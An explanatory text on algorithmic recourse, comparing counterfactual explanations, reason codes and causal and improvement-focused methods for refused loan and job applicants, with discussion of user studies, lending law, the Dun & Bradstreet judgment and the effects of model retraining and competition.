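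They also compared costs for 50 people whom a model had classed as risky borrowers in the German Credit data. The actions recommended by earlier approaches cost 39% more on average than the causal ones with a logistic regression, and 65% more with a decision tree. They prove that the lowest-cost intervention can't cost more than the action taken from a counterfactual, so the percentages only measure the size of the gap, under an assumed causal graph and cost formula.

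The formula for effort divides each change by the range of that feature in the data. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, the ordinary method recommended waiting six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which counted as 42% less effort. This figure implies that borrowing $800 less takes as much effort as waiting about two and a half years. Some people would accept that trade-off, but a man who needs the full amount for a car repair would not. The causal model improves the prediction of what an action will do, but it does not measure how hard the action is.

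### When nobody knows the causal equations

The savings example works because the equation is given. Suppose the applicant really saves 10% of her salary. Her present salary and balance are the same as before, but the unobserved part of her balance is $17,500 instead of $2,500. A raise to $85,000 now brings her balance to $26,000 and her total to $215,000, so the bank refuses her. She would have needed a raise of almost $17,000. The bank cannot tell from her application which equation is hers.

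Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations. They offer two ways to look for actions that will probably work when, for instance, only the causal graph (which features affect which) is known. The first assumes that unobserved influences follow a normal distribution and averages over many equations that could fit the data. The second makes no assumption about the form of the equations and estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant.

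Both gave more reliable recommendations than methods that commit to a single set of equations. But according to *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey, those results came from synthetic data, where the researchers know the true equations because they wrote them. The survey adds that extracting a causal model from observed data is very hard. Advice based on an average can also fail for an individual. If half of the similar applicants save 50% of any raise and half save 10%, the average is 30%, as in the original example, but the advice would fail for those who save 10%.

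Causal recourse is better than this suggests, because advice taken straight from a counterfactual also assumes a causal model, in which no feature affects any other, and that model is usually wrong. A loan officer who knows only that changing jobs resets the length of employment could prevent the failure described at the start of this section without estimating any equations. Rough causal knowledge is probably better than none, provided the bank presents the resulting advice as likely to work and does not promise approval.

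### What a change costs the person who makes it

Distance in the data is a poor proxy for effort because its scale depends on who else is in the data. Barocas and colleagues suggest measuring the burden of a change in money, effort or time, and note that this burden varies from person to person. In the car-loan study, distance was somewhat related to willingness to act, but two applicants with identical files have the same distance for the same change, even if one would find it harder to make.

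*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) describes an applicant who is told in a letter to raise her income by $10,000 but can't work extra shifts because she has a small child to care for. She might easily have used less of her credit limit by paying for some purchases with a debit card, but the letter doesn't indicate that this would help.

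Software can ask people what they find hard to change. In the two-session study, weights estimated from each person's answers predicted most later choices, but Upadhyay and colleagues warn that this kind of method may need very many comparisons. They also describe GAM Coach, an interactive tool in which people set acceptable ranges for features and rate how hard each is to change. Its users preferred personalised plans to the default ones, but the tool works only for linear or approximately linear models and treats features as independent.

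That last limitation can make a stated preference harmful, because preferences can correct the weights in a distance but do not supply the missing facts about what an action does. Suppose the applicant has a job offer at $50,000 and truthfully says that her income is easy to change. A program that uses this answer but omits the link between income and length of employment will favor counterfactual A even more strongly, and she will end up with a score of 4.0.

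People may also be unable to list every constraint in advance, and a bank that tried to learn them all would have to ask about health, family and plans for the future. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, since the bank would intrude on people's lives to give them more control. The bank could instead offer several routes to approval and let the applicant choose based on her circumstances, but this would risk revealing its model.

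### Planning courses when the algorithm doesn't know the timetable

Upadhyay and colleagues tested what happens when advice ignores something important about a person's situation. They compared counterfactuals with reason codes, which are short lists of the features that counted most and don't include target values. They expected counterfactuals to produce more successful reapplications, but slower ones when the advice clashed with circumstances missing from the algorithm's data.

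The participants were online workers who played college career counsellors. In each task, an employer had turned down a student for an internship. The participant saw the student's résumé, which rated four skills from zero to five stars, and an explanation of the rejection, presented as feedback from a hiring manager. The counterfactual explanation showed the most similar résumé that the model would have accepted. The reason codes listed three skills to improve, in order of importance.

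The participant then chose up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters. Each course added one star to a skill, and a successful résumé needed at least three more stars. The model was a logistic regression with weights of 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 for the four skills. It added up weighted features, much as the invented bank does.

Speed mattered because the students were struggling to pay rent and risked eviction. Participants earned a bonus of 10 cents for a successful plan that took one semester, 5 cents for two and 1 cent for three, though in practice no successful plan took less than two. The employer's model had no information about rent or timetables.

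The researchers varied the timetable. In "aligned" tasks, all seven combinations of courses that led to acceptance could be finished in two semesters. In "misaligned" tasks, only one of the seven could. The courses in the counterfactual took three semesters, and the most important skill was not offered in the first semester. After two practice tasks, every participant completed three tasks of each kind with each type of explanation, in random order. The researchers excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks, which left 100 of 118 people in the first experiment, 100 of 125 in the second and 102 of 130 in the third.

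The second experiment replaced the counterfactual with feature attributions, shown as a bar chart of how much each skill counted relative to the others. The third showed two counterfactuals side by side and added "semi-aligned" tasks, in which one of the two could be finished in two semesters.

| Measure | Experiment 1: counterfactual / reason codes | Experiment 2: attributions / reason codes | Experiment 3: two counterfactuals / reason codes |
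|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted applications | 78.5% / 77.2% | 81.0% / 79.2% | 88.1% / 72.3%* |
| Semesters, aligned | 2.00 / 2.08* | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.00 / 2.01 |
| Semesters, semi-aligned | | | 2.13 / 2.34* |
| Semesters, misaligned | 2.90 / 2.47* | 2.62 / 2.52* | 2.95 / 2.36* |
| Preferred by | 74% / 26%* | 76% / 24%* | 75% / 25%* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, and fewer semesters are better. In the first experiment, a single counterfactual did not lead to more acceptances than reason codes. Counterfactuals saved a little time when the timetable suited the advice but added much more when it didn't. Upadhyay and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.38 for the time saved and 0.61 for the time added, counting 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large.

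The counterfactuals were correct, so anyone who chose exactly the recommended courses would have been accepted. More than a fifth of applications made with counterfactuals still failed, so participants must have departed from the advice in those cases, perhaps to save a semester. Some wrote that they had followed part of it and chosen other courses to make up the difference. Most followed it closely, and their comments mentioned time less often than comments about reason codes did.

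The figures for semesters include only accepted applications, so failed attempts at a fast plan are left out of the average. This could make reason codes look better than they are if they encouraged participants to take risks. In the first experiment, the bias is too small to explain the result. Reason codes led to acceptance in about 77% of misaligned tasks, and an average of 2.47 semesters means that roughly half of these successes took two. Participants with reason codes therefore gained acceptance in two semesters in about 40% of misaligned tasks, compared with about 8% for counterfactuals if their acceptance rate was near its overall average.

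The third experiment involves a real trade-off. If acceptance rates in the misaligned tasks were close to the overall ones, the results for every 100 students would be about:

| | Accepted after two semesters | Accepted after three | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two counterfactuals | 4 | 84 | 12 |
| Reason codes | 46 | 26 | 28 |

Upadhyay and colleagues treat the number of semesters in misaligned tasks as the main outcome, and reason codes perform clearly better by that measure. A student who would lose her home in the third semester would also prefer reason codes. A student who could wait but could not risk a second refusal would be better off with the two counterfactuals.

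They also argue that misaligned tasks are closer to real life, since no algorithm knows everything that matters to a person. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how often misalignment is serious enough to spoil the advice. In the first experiment, reason codes lost 0.08 semesters in aligned tasks and saved 0.43 in misaligned ones, so they would save time on average if more than about one case in six were misaligned. That threshold applies only to this task and timetable, and nobody has measured how often loan cases are misaligned.

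Several features of the task favoured reason codes. All skills used the same scale, more stars always helped, and the ranking reflected the model's true weights. Participants could also use all four courses without penalty when three or four were enough, so it hardly mattered that reason codes gave no target. By contrast, an applicant who reads "income" in a bank's letter may not know whether the bank requires $2,000 more or $20,000 more.

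In every experiment, about three quarters of participants preferred the other explanation to reason codes. Those who liked counterfactuals praised their exact numbers. A minority found them misleading because they showed only one successful path, and one person wrote that reason codes felt "more like advice". As in the drink-driving experiment, people's opinions of the explanations poorly predicted how well they performed with them. But the preference question showed a résumé and both explanations without the timetable that had made counterfactuals perform badly, so participants may have been judging which format is better when there is no timetable to work around. Their preference did match the results for aligned tasks in the first experiment.

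The participants played counsellors on a screen, and none had been refused anything in the study. They received all the relevant circumstances in writing, had no more than a few cents at stake, and planned actions they would never take. A real applicant knows her own life better and might reject unsuitable advice more readily, but she might also be anxious and consider only the path described in the letter. Upadhyay and colleagues describe their negative results as proof that counterfactuals can fail in this way, which is a modest and sound reading. The experiments are weaker evidence that reason codes would serve refused borrowers better.

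### What American lenders send

American lenders have sent reason codes for decades. According to Barocas and colleagues (2019), a lender that refuses credit must state its specific reasons, usually no more than four. The sample form attached to Regulation B, which implements the federal law against discrimination in lending, includes "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "length of employment". Under the official interpretation, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. For example, it may write "length of residence", even though "too short a period of residence" would tell the applicant more.

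Such a letter can omit both the direction and the size of the necessary change. Participants in the course-planning task always knew that they had to add stars, so their success with reason codes does not carry over directly to such letters.

The same interpretation suggests two ways to choose the reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. If people who just pass at the invented bank average (48, 6, 2), the refused applicant trails them by 0.3 points on income and 0.2 on years in the job, so her letter would list those two. If all applicants average (40, 9, 3), she trails only on years in the job, so her letter would list that alone. Neither letter mentions cards, although cancelling one would get her the loan.

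This is less of a defect than it seems, because Barocas and colleagues see reason codes as a justification, which tells people what counted against them whether or not they can do anything about it. Lawmakers also hoped that rejected applicants would learn from reason codes. The legislative history of the American law predicted a "pervasive and valuable educational benefit" for them.

Researchers have paid little attention to such settings. In his master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Finding Recourse for Algorithmic Recourse*, Buszydlik (2024) reviewed 127 publications to see how researchers understood the problem that recourse is meant to solve. He found that most develop new ways to generate counterfactuals, and that the real systems in which people might need recourse remain "largely uncharted". He also studied a model that a large Dutch city had developed to help detect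 welfare fraud. The people involved in that case include officials, experts and the system's owners as well as the person under suspicion, and a recommendation to change a feature is only a small part of what might help. He proposes that computer scientists think of recourse as the task of building mechanisms that help people improve their outcomes.

### What the Court of Justice said about changed data

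European law has moved closer to counterfactual explanations. The Court of Justice's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) concerned a woman in Austria whom a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her as too great a risk. When she asked how the assessment had reached that rating, the credit agency gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

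The Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people in her position a genuine right to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues had not found such a right in the regulation in 2017. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

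Under paragraph 62 of the judgment, the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible, for profiling of this kind, to tell the person the extent to which a variation in the data used would have led to a different result. In its own summary of the case, the Court of Justice writes that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

The wording permits this kind of explanation but does not require it, and leaves the assessment to the national court. The formal ruling at the end of the judgment, which states how the regulation must be interpreted, does not mention variations. The paragraph also does not require the nearest counterfactual. A person can also learn how a change in her data would affect her score from a statement that each credit card lowers it by half a point, and perhaps from a set of several counterfactuals.

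According to the judgment, the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly unless they understand the reasons for it. The Court of Justice cites no evidence that information about variations produces this understanding, though a court deciding a point of law would not normally be expected to. The studies of understanding described earlier do not provide enough evidence either, because none of them tested whether people could successfully contest a decision.

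### When a legal duty rests on an untested proxy

Suppose the refused applicant holds one credit card, but the bank has recorded two by mistake. With the correct record, her score would have been 5.0 and the bank would have approved her. The bank sends her counterfactual A, which is clear and true of its model. It tells her that she needs $5,000 more income, but not that the number of cards affects her score, so she has no reason to question the record. Counterfactual B would have pointed her to the error.

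On a fair reading of the judgment, counterfactual A alone should not satisfy the bank's duty, since it doesn't tell the applicant which data the bank used. She also has a separate right to see those data. Companies and regulators may nonetheless accept any true statement about how a variation in the data would change the decision, because that is easier to check. A regulator can run the model once to see whether a counterfactual flips the decision, but needs a study with people to find out whether applicants who receive it can spot a mistake. If only the first check counts, a bank could fully meet its obligation while its customers remain unable to contest its decisions.

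A bank might also prefer to send a counterfactual about income, which few people can dispute, rather than one about a record that could be wrong. Barocas and colleagues therefore want lenders to disclose how they generate explanations, and suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. They also call for research on what people do after receiving an explanation, starting with records of how earlier applicants eventually succeeded.

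As a further safeguard, the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment requires a company that claims trade secrecy to give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. An authority with access to the model could find that an explanation leaves out the feature most worth disputing, which the applicant cannot tell from the letter.

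## Whether following the advice brings approval and real improvement

Suppose the refused applicant's present employer gives her the $5,000 raise described in counterfactual A. She reapplies at once with (50, 5, 2) and scores exactly 5.0, but the bank has meanwhile raised its threshold from 5.0 to 5.2, so it refuses her again. If she had cancelled a card instead, as in counterfactual B, she would also have scored 5.0 and been refused. A search for the smallest change stops at the decision boundary, so following its advice no longer brings approval if the bank tightens the rule even slightly.

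### When the bank updates its model

Lenders retrain their models as new data arrive. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) measured how often advice would still lead to approval after retraining. They trained a model on one dataset and generated advice for the people it refused. They then trained a second model of the same type on a later or corrected version of the data, or on data from another place, and counted how often it rejected the recommended profiles. The table shows the lowest and highest rejection rates across up to six types of model, excluding cases where a method found no advice.

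| Data for the old and new models | Wachter and colleagues' method | Actionable recourse (limited to values found in the data) |
|---|---|---|
| Bail decisions, 1978 and 1980 | 0.1% to 100% | 0% to 96.6% |
| Students in Jordan and in Kuwait | 30.3% to 100% | 76.6% to 90% |
| German Credit, original and corrected | 0% to 36.8% | 0% to 100% |

Recommendations could fail even when the models were accurate. On the bail data, logistic regression was about 95% accurate in both years, yet the 1980 model rejected 98% of the profiles that Wachter and colleagues' method had recommended using the 1978 model. For causal recourse, which Rawal and colleagues could test only on German Credit, the share of profiles rejected ranged from 0% with logistic regression to 96% with a random forest.

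The student figures are the least relevant to an applicant. They come from 129 students in Jordan and 122 in Kuwait, and a student who gets advice from a Jordanian model would not normally reapply to a Kuwaiti one. The ranges are also very wide, so no single figure can describe how often advice fails, which depends on the model, the method and the change in the data.

Rawal and colleagues also prove that advice requiring smaller changes is more likely to fail when the model changes. They divide the distance to a recommended profile into the part that reaches the old boundary and the part beyond it. They assume that the boundary is as likely to move one way as the other on average, and that the first part has the same distribution whether the advice requires small or large changes. Any extra distance then takes the person further past the old boundary, where a change in the model is less likely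 to lead to her rejection.

The bank example shows why the second assumption matters. A larger change makes advice safer only if it leaves a margin beyond the decision boundary. An income of $60,000 requires a larger change than counterfactual A, and it easily clears the new threshold with a score of 6.0. Counterfactual B also requires a larger change than A (a distance of 1 compared with 0.5), but it fails as soon as A does because all of the extra change goes into reaching the boundary.

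For a linear model whose boundary moves against applicants by a distance $\delta$, they derive the share of advice that fails as

$$Q = 1-e^{-\rho\delta}.$$

This assumes the search has a constant chance of stopping at each point beyond the boundary, which makes the average margin $1/\rho$. If the bank's advice overshot by 0.1 points on average and the threshold rose by 0.2, about 86% of it would fail. With an average margin of 0.4, about 39% would fail.

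Robust recourse builds in such a margin. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced ROAR, which searches for advice that stays valid under a set of possible changes to the model. If the invented bank's set included thresholds up to 5.2, its letter would give $52,000 as the target income. That requires a $7,000 raise instead of the $5,000 raise in counterfactual A, and the extra $2,000 is unnecessary if the threshold never changes.

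### Choosing among equally accurate models

Advice can fail even if the data stay almost the same. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) cites work in which retraining a model from different starting weights, or after removing one data point, invalidated recommendations. Many models can fit the same data about equally well yet give different predictions for the same person, which researchers call model multiplicity.

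Suppose a second formula predicts repayment as well as the bank's own but drops the term for cards and requires a score of 6.0. Counterfactual A scores 5.0 + 1.0 = 6.0 and still leads to approval, but B scores 5.5 and does not. An applicant who cancelled a card would lose her approval because a programmer chose one good model over another.

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that robust advice is the wrong remedy because it makes applicants do all the work. They prove that, if a type of model can fit any labelling of the training data, a randomly chosen good model is more likely to approve a profile the more strongly approved cases dominate around it. Areas where approved cases dominate usually reflect what the majority does. In hiring, for example, robust advice may favour a formal degree over a self-taught route.

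In their experiments, more robust advice generally went with larger gaps between demographic groups in the distance from people's current features to the recommended ones. Part of this may be mechanical, because they measure the gap as an absolute difference. If robustness doubled the distance for everybody, the gap would double too, although the ratio between the groups would stay the same.

Their alternative is for the institution to train several good models and deploy one that honours its earlier advice. If a randomly chosen model would approve a person's new profile with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independently drawn models would do so is

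$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With ten models, a probability of 0.3 rises to 0.97, while a probability of 0.05 rises only to 0.40. People near the boundary gain the most.

This guarantee covers one person at a time, but a bank deploys the same model for everyone. If 100 applicants each have an independent 50% chance of approval under each of ten models, the formula gives each applicant a 99.9% chance that at least one model would approve them. The best single model, however, would approve only about 58 of the 100. Choosing among the models would help much more if each model tended to approve or refuse applicants as a group.

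Ganesh and colleagues therefore also tested choosing a single model, in 7,020 runs on 39 datasets. Picking the best of ten models raised the share of advice that remained valid, and picking from 100 raised it further, though not always to 100%. The gains were largest where that share had been moderate. Choosing a model this way also does not guarantee that the advice will work with other lenders, whereas an applicant with a comfortable margin may satisfy several.

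The proposal seems fair, since the bank controls when and how its model changes and the applicant does not. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, go further and object that recourse itself deflects responsibility from institutions. They compare it to a landlord whose building violated fire regulations and who tells the tenants that a flat without furniture or books would not have burned. Choosing a model by how many returning applicants it approves also carries a risk, because that count does not measure whether they will repay.

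### How advice can defeat itself

In the cases so far, the model changed for reasons unrelated to the advice. Advice can also cause the change. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, describe a company that screens applicants for software jobs by their degrees and by their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. With invented numbers, and with GitHub activity as the only feature, the process could go like this:

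1. Of 100 past applicants who were active on GitHub, 70 were qualified. Of 100 inactive ones, 20 were. The company invites people if at least half of those with similar profiles are qualified, so it invites the active ones.
2. It advises the 100 inactive applicants to publish code more often. They all install a tool that does this automatically, and still only 20 of them are qualified.
3. The company interviews them and adds the results to its data, which now contain 200 active profiles, 90 of them from qualified people. That is 45%.
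4. The refitted model turns away active applicants. The advice no longer works, and the next genuine enthusiast also loses an invitation.

König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if it survives this process. Let $\widehat{L}(x)$ be 1 if the original model accepts profile $x$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\widehat{L}^m(x)$ be the same for the best possible model after refitting. They require

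$$\widehat{L}^m(x)\ \ge\ \widehat{L}(x)$$

for every profile considered, however much of the new data comes from people who followed advice. The requirement holds if, once someone's new profile is known, learning what action they took on the advice gives no further information about whether they are qualified. It fails in the GitHub example, where an active applicant who acted on the advice is less likely to be qualified than one who was active all along.

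Whether advice is self-defeating depends on whether a feature is a cause or an effect of what the model predicts. A degree teaches people to program, so it is a cause of being a qualified programmer, while GitHub activity is an effect. König and colleagues prove that, if no unobserved factor influences more than one of the variables, advice can be self-defeating in only two cases. Either it recommends changing an effect, or an effect influenced who received advice or what they were advised to do.

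Advice can fail even when the recommended change helps, though this is less obvious than the danger of recommending a change to an effect. In one example, the only rejected applicants are people with no degree and no GitHub activity, and they are advised to get a degree. A degree really does help, but their inactivity had shown that they were poor at working independently. Only 18% of those who get the degree on advice are qualified, compared with 55% of the original degree holders. If the people who followed the advice make up a fifth of the data, the refitted model rejects everyone with a degree, including the original holders.

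The only general protection is a model and a recourse method that ignore effects altogether, which could cost the model much of its accuracy. König and colleagues identify two milder conditions. Under either of them, advice that changes only causes stays valid, even if the model itself uses effects:

- The unobserved influences are drawn afresh before the person reapplies. A patient's risk on a given day may depend on the weather, for instance, and yesterday's weather says nothing about today's.
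- The unobserved influences stay the same, but their combined effect can be worked out from the observed features. This covers common equations in which the influences are simply added to, or multiplied by, a linear function of the causes.

The simulations used five kinds of artificial data and one model of college grades fitted to real records. Each setting had one cause and one effect of the predicted outcome, and the researchers made the effect easier to change. Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse therefore recommended changing the effect. In the college example, refitting the predictive model cut the acceptance rate of people who had followed that advice by nearly 80%. People who followed advice restricted to causes kept their acceptance rate in every setting, including some that the proofs do not cover.

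The 80% figure shows how badly things can go under conditions chosen to reveal the problem, not how often banks' letters fail. All the simulated applicants followed the advice, and the researchers made the damaging changes easy. A single applicant who followed unusual advice would hardly affect the refitted model.

### When places are limited

People who follow advice can also end up competing for the same places, even if the model is not refitted. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four candidates and two places. The two best candidates get in, and the lower of their scores, 0.51, becomes the target for the other two. Both rejected candidates raise their scores to about 0.51 and reapply, but two newcomers also apply, and one has a higher score. That newcomer takes one place, so only one of the two candidates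 who followed the advice can get in.

Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated 50 rounds of competition for limited places. In each round, a model scores all candidates and the top $k$ leave with a place. The rest receive advice on how to reach the score of the lowest-ranked successful candidate. They may follow it exactly, do more or less than advised, or ignore it, and new candidates join them for the next round. The researchers measured reliability as the probability that someone who took the recommended action gets a place. Across nine combinations of settings, they rarely found reliable advice.

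Ceccon and colleagues point out that these simulations assumed rejected candidates never give up, all features are equally hard to change, and everyone reapplies immediately. If nobody gives up, more and more experienced candidates compete for the same places, which probably makes the advice look less reliable than it would be in practice. Their simulation lets candidates drop out or wait before reapplying, and their method learns what score to recommend so that the advice stays valid for a set number of rounds. They report a better balance between how often people can carry out the advice and how often it works when they do.

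If 100 people fully follow their advice and there are 20 places, at least 80 of them will be rejected. When the number of places is fixed, no method can give reliable advice unless few people follow it fully. This matters more for jobs and university places than for the invented bank, which lends to anyone above its threshold unless it runs short of money.

In *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, Altmeyer and colleagues (2023) studied how one group's recourse affects everyone else when a model is repeatedly refitted. They ran several counterfactual methods on benchmark datasets and found that the data and the model changed enough to impede recourse in some situations. They also found ways to reduce these changes. They describe the effect as a hidden external cost, since people who never received the advice may be worse off because of it.

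According to Fonseca and colleagues, that study assumed that following the advice guarantees a positive outcome, that people make exactly the recommended changes, and that the model is retrained on all past data at every step. The first assumption is doubtful for loans. If the refitted model counts everyone who acted as a success, it will tend to become more lenient. In the GitHub example, the model became stricter because most of the people who acted were still unqualified. The direction of change depends on whether the advice makes people better at what the model predicts.

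### Approval without improvement

Suppose income and years in the job are the only features in the bank's files that affect whether a customer repays. The number of cards can still help the bank predict repayment if people who manage money badly both open more cards and miss more payments. The applicant follows counterfactual B and cancels a card. Her score rises to 5.0 and the bank approves her, but her chance of repaying has not changed.

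König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, also show how advice can bring approval without improvement. In their example, a hospital admits visitors according to their predicted risk of having Covid. Taking cough drops suppresses a symptom and lowers a visitor's predicted risk, but the visitor remains just as infectious. If the hospital promised to admit visitors who followed such advice, it would have to admit infectious people. If it updated its model and broke the promise, the visitors' effort would be wasted.

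Their method searches for the cheapest action that changes the real outcome. If $x$ is the person's present profile, $a$ an action and $Y^{\text{post}}$ the outcome afterwards (1 for repaying), it solves

$$\arg\min_{a}\ \mathrm{cost}(a,x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\bigl(Y^{\text{post}}=1 \mid \mathrm{do}(a),\,x\bigr)\ \ge\ \bar\gamma .$$

Here $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the person carries out the action, and $\bar\gamma$ is the required probability of a good outcome. The bank's decision does not appear in the formula. Cancelling a card has no effect on repayment, so the method would never recommend it.

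Approval still has to follow, or the applicant will have improved for nothing. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup prove that if the model's average score for people who take an action equals their true probability $\gamma$ of a good outcome, and the model accepts scores above $t$, the chance of acceptance is at least

$$\frac{\gamma-t}{1-t}.$$

With $t=0.5$, a 95% chance of improvement guarantees at least a 90% chance of acceptance, and a 75% chance of improvement guarantees at least a 50% chance. An ideal ordinary model meets the condition for advice based on the average effect in a group of similar people, but advice tailored to an individual needs a model that also takes the person's earlier profile into account.

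They compared the methods on four artificial or partly artificial datasets. In the three where people could influence the prediction with little effort and without improving, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse led almost nobody to improve. For programmers, both methods recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, while the new method recommended a degree or work experience. The new method's advice took more effort to follow, but it remained almost as effective when the model was replaced with another equally accurate one, unlike the other methods' advice.

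These results assumed correct causal knowledge, and the method needs more of it than causal recourse does, because the bank must also know which features affect repayment. If people with long service repay more reliably because they are cautious by temperament, staying longer in a job would not make an applicant more likely to repay. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup reply, correctly, that nobody can guide action without causal knowledge. Still, a wrong causal assumption would mislead the applicant more in a letter presented as recommending real improvement than in counterfactual A, because the letter's claim is stronger.

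Improvement is also the wrong goal for someone who was already a good risk. If cards carried no information about repayment, the applicant with two cards would be as safe as an approved customer with one. She would have grounds to contest the refusal, and advising her to earn more would make her compensate for the bank's mistake. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup treat contesting as a separate aim. They recommend an additional explanation for someone whom a model rates as a Covid risk because of their country of origin. The explanation would reveal that reason, even though the person cannot change it.

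### Why more approvals can mean more mistakes

Even advice that makes people better borrowers can lead to more wrong decisions. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, compare a model's error rate before and after people follow advice. Take 100 refused applicants who each have a 0.2 probability of repaying, and suppose the bank approves anyone whose probability is at least 0.5. The advice brings them exactly to the boundary:

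| Situation | Decision | Would repay | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | Refuse all | 20 | 20 |
| Following the advice raises their probability of repaying to 0.5 | Approve all | 50 | 50 |
| Following the advice changes their features only | Approve all | 20 | 80 |

In the middle row, the chance of a wrong decision rises from 0.2 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing, even though every applicant has improved. Fokkema and colleagues call the middle row the compliant case and the bottom row the defiant case. They avoid the word "gaming" because people may follow the advice in good faith and still not become better borrowers.

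They prove that the error rate must rise in both cases under these conditions:

- Before anyone receives advice, the model makes as few errors as possible, and both kinds of error count equally.
- At the boundary, the good and the bad outcome are equally likely.
- Larger changes cost more, so the cheapest advice stops at the boundary.
- At least some refused people follow the advice.

An imperfect model gives the same result if it is accurate enough about the people it refuses. In the defiant case, at least half of those who act must be people who would have defaulted. The compliant case requires a somewhat larger share if the probability at the boundary is not exactly 0.5.

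Advice that takes applicants well beyond the boundary can avoid the problem. If the 100 applicants reached a repayment probability of 0.9, the bank would approve them all and be wrong about 10 of them, half as many as before. The improvement-focused method can aim for such a probability, but the applicant would need to put in more effort. Fokkema and colleagues note that the usual methods do not account for this probability, so if advice from those methods avoids raising the error rate, it does so by luck.

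In experiments on three artificial datasets, the error rate rose for nearly every model. On a dataset of two interlocking half-moons, the error rate of logistic regression rose from 0.13 to 0.32. The clearest exception was logistic regression on two nested circles, where the error rate fell from 0.52 to 0.36. It started high because a straight boundary separates nested circles poorly.

On census data, the result depended heavily on the model. With Wachter and colleagues' method, the error rate rose from 0.16 to between 0.27 and 0.38 for five neural networks, but fell from 0.15 to 0.05 for boosted trees. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that such exceptions may occur when a model is hardly better than guessing about the people it refuses. That seems doubtful here, because the boosted trees were among the most accurate models. Nobody knows what would have happened to these people after they changed,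 so the researchers trained another classifier to estimate it. The reliability of the error rates therefore depends on how accurate that classifier's predictions are for altered profiles.

### Who bears the harm

A higher error rate is an imperfect measure of harm. Suppose the bank earns $1,000 from each repaid loan and loses $1,000 on each default, which would justify a threshold of 0.5. Refusing all 100 applicants earns it nothing. In the compliant case, it earns $50,000 from the 50 who repay and loses $50,000 on the others, so it again earns nothing. Its errors still more than double, because a refusal counts as an error only if the applicant would have repaid, and few would have before.

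In the compliant case, 50 applicants have a loan they can repay, which none had before, and 50 have worked to qualify for a loan on which they will default. In the defiant case, 80 default and the bank loses $60,000. Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is unsuitable for broad adoption unless it is almost always beneficial. The defiant case supports this conclusion well, but the compliant case supports it less clearly, because whether 50 repaid loans outweigh 50 defaults depends on how a default affects the borrower, which an error rate does not measure.

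A bank that expects people to follow its advice can also change its model in advance. Suppose it knows that every customer within half a point below the threshold will cancel a card to get a loan, and that cancelling has no effect on repayment. If it raises the threshold from 5.0 to 5.5, the same people get loans as before it gave any advice, but those who score between 5.0 and 5.5 must first cancel a card. This burdens both applicants and the bank without changing any decision. Fokkema and colleagues prove that, if the bank can exactly offset the effect of the advice in this way, the lowest error rate it can achieve is the same with recourse as without it.

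If the required change does make people more likely to repay, the same strategy can reduce the error rate, because the same customers get loans and fewer of them default. This is the only case in Fokkema and colleagues' analysis where recourse has an advantage, but their measure leaves out the effort of customers who would previously have got the loan without changing anything.

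## How to test the construct validity of a counterfactual study

A researcher studying the bank's letters could record approvals, repayments, quiz scores or ratings, and each supports a different conclusion. Before choosing, it helps to write the intended conclusion in the form "measure M supports conclusion C about people P in setting S". For the drink-driving experiment, this might be "The share of correct answers (M) supports the conclusion that counterfactuals help people judge cases slightly better than the verdict alone does (C), for people like the 127 participants (P), in one session with feedback during training (S)." The same data would support the sentence far less well if C were "counterfactuals help people understand AI systems" and P and S were left out.

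*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a similar document, the "Validity Case", for institutions that rely on AI. It states the claim behind a decision, the evidence for it, the limits of its use, and what happens if the evidence fails, such as narrowing the use or withdrawing the claim. In one example, an employer takes a forecast that an applicant will soon leave as a sign that the applicant lacks diligence. The forecast may be accurate, but it doesn't measure diligence.

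The next step is to list the ways of getting a good score without C being true. Suppose people who read counterfactual A ($5,000 more income) predict 80% of the bank's decisions about other applicants correctly:

| Rival explanation of the 80% | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Most of the right answers are "refuse" | Compare with the score for always answering "refuse" |
| Readers remember the profile in the letter | Ask only about profiles that no letter contains |
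| They already knew that banks prefer high incomes | Include applicants for whom common sense fails, such as (50, 5, 4) |
| The letter gave them one more example of a decision | Show another group the same profile as an ordinary past case |
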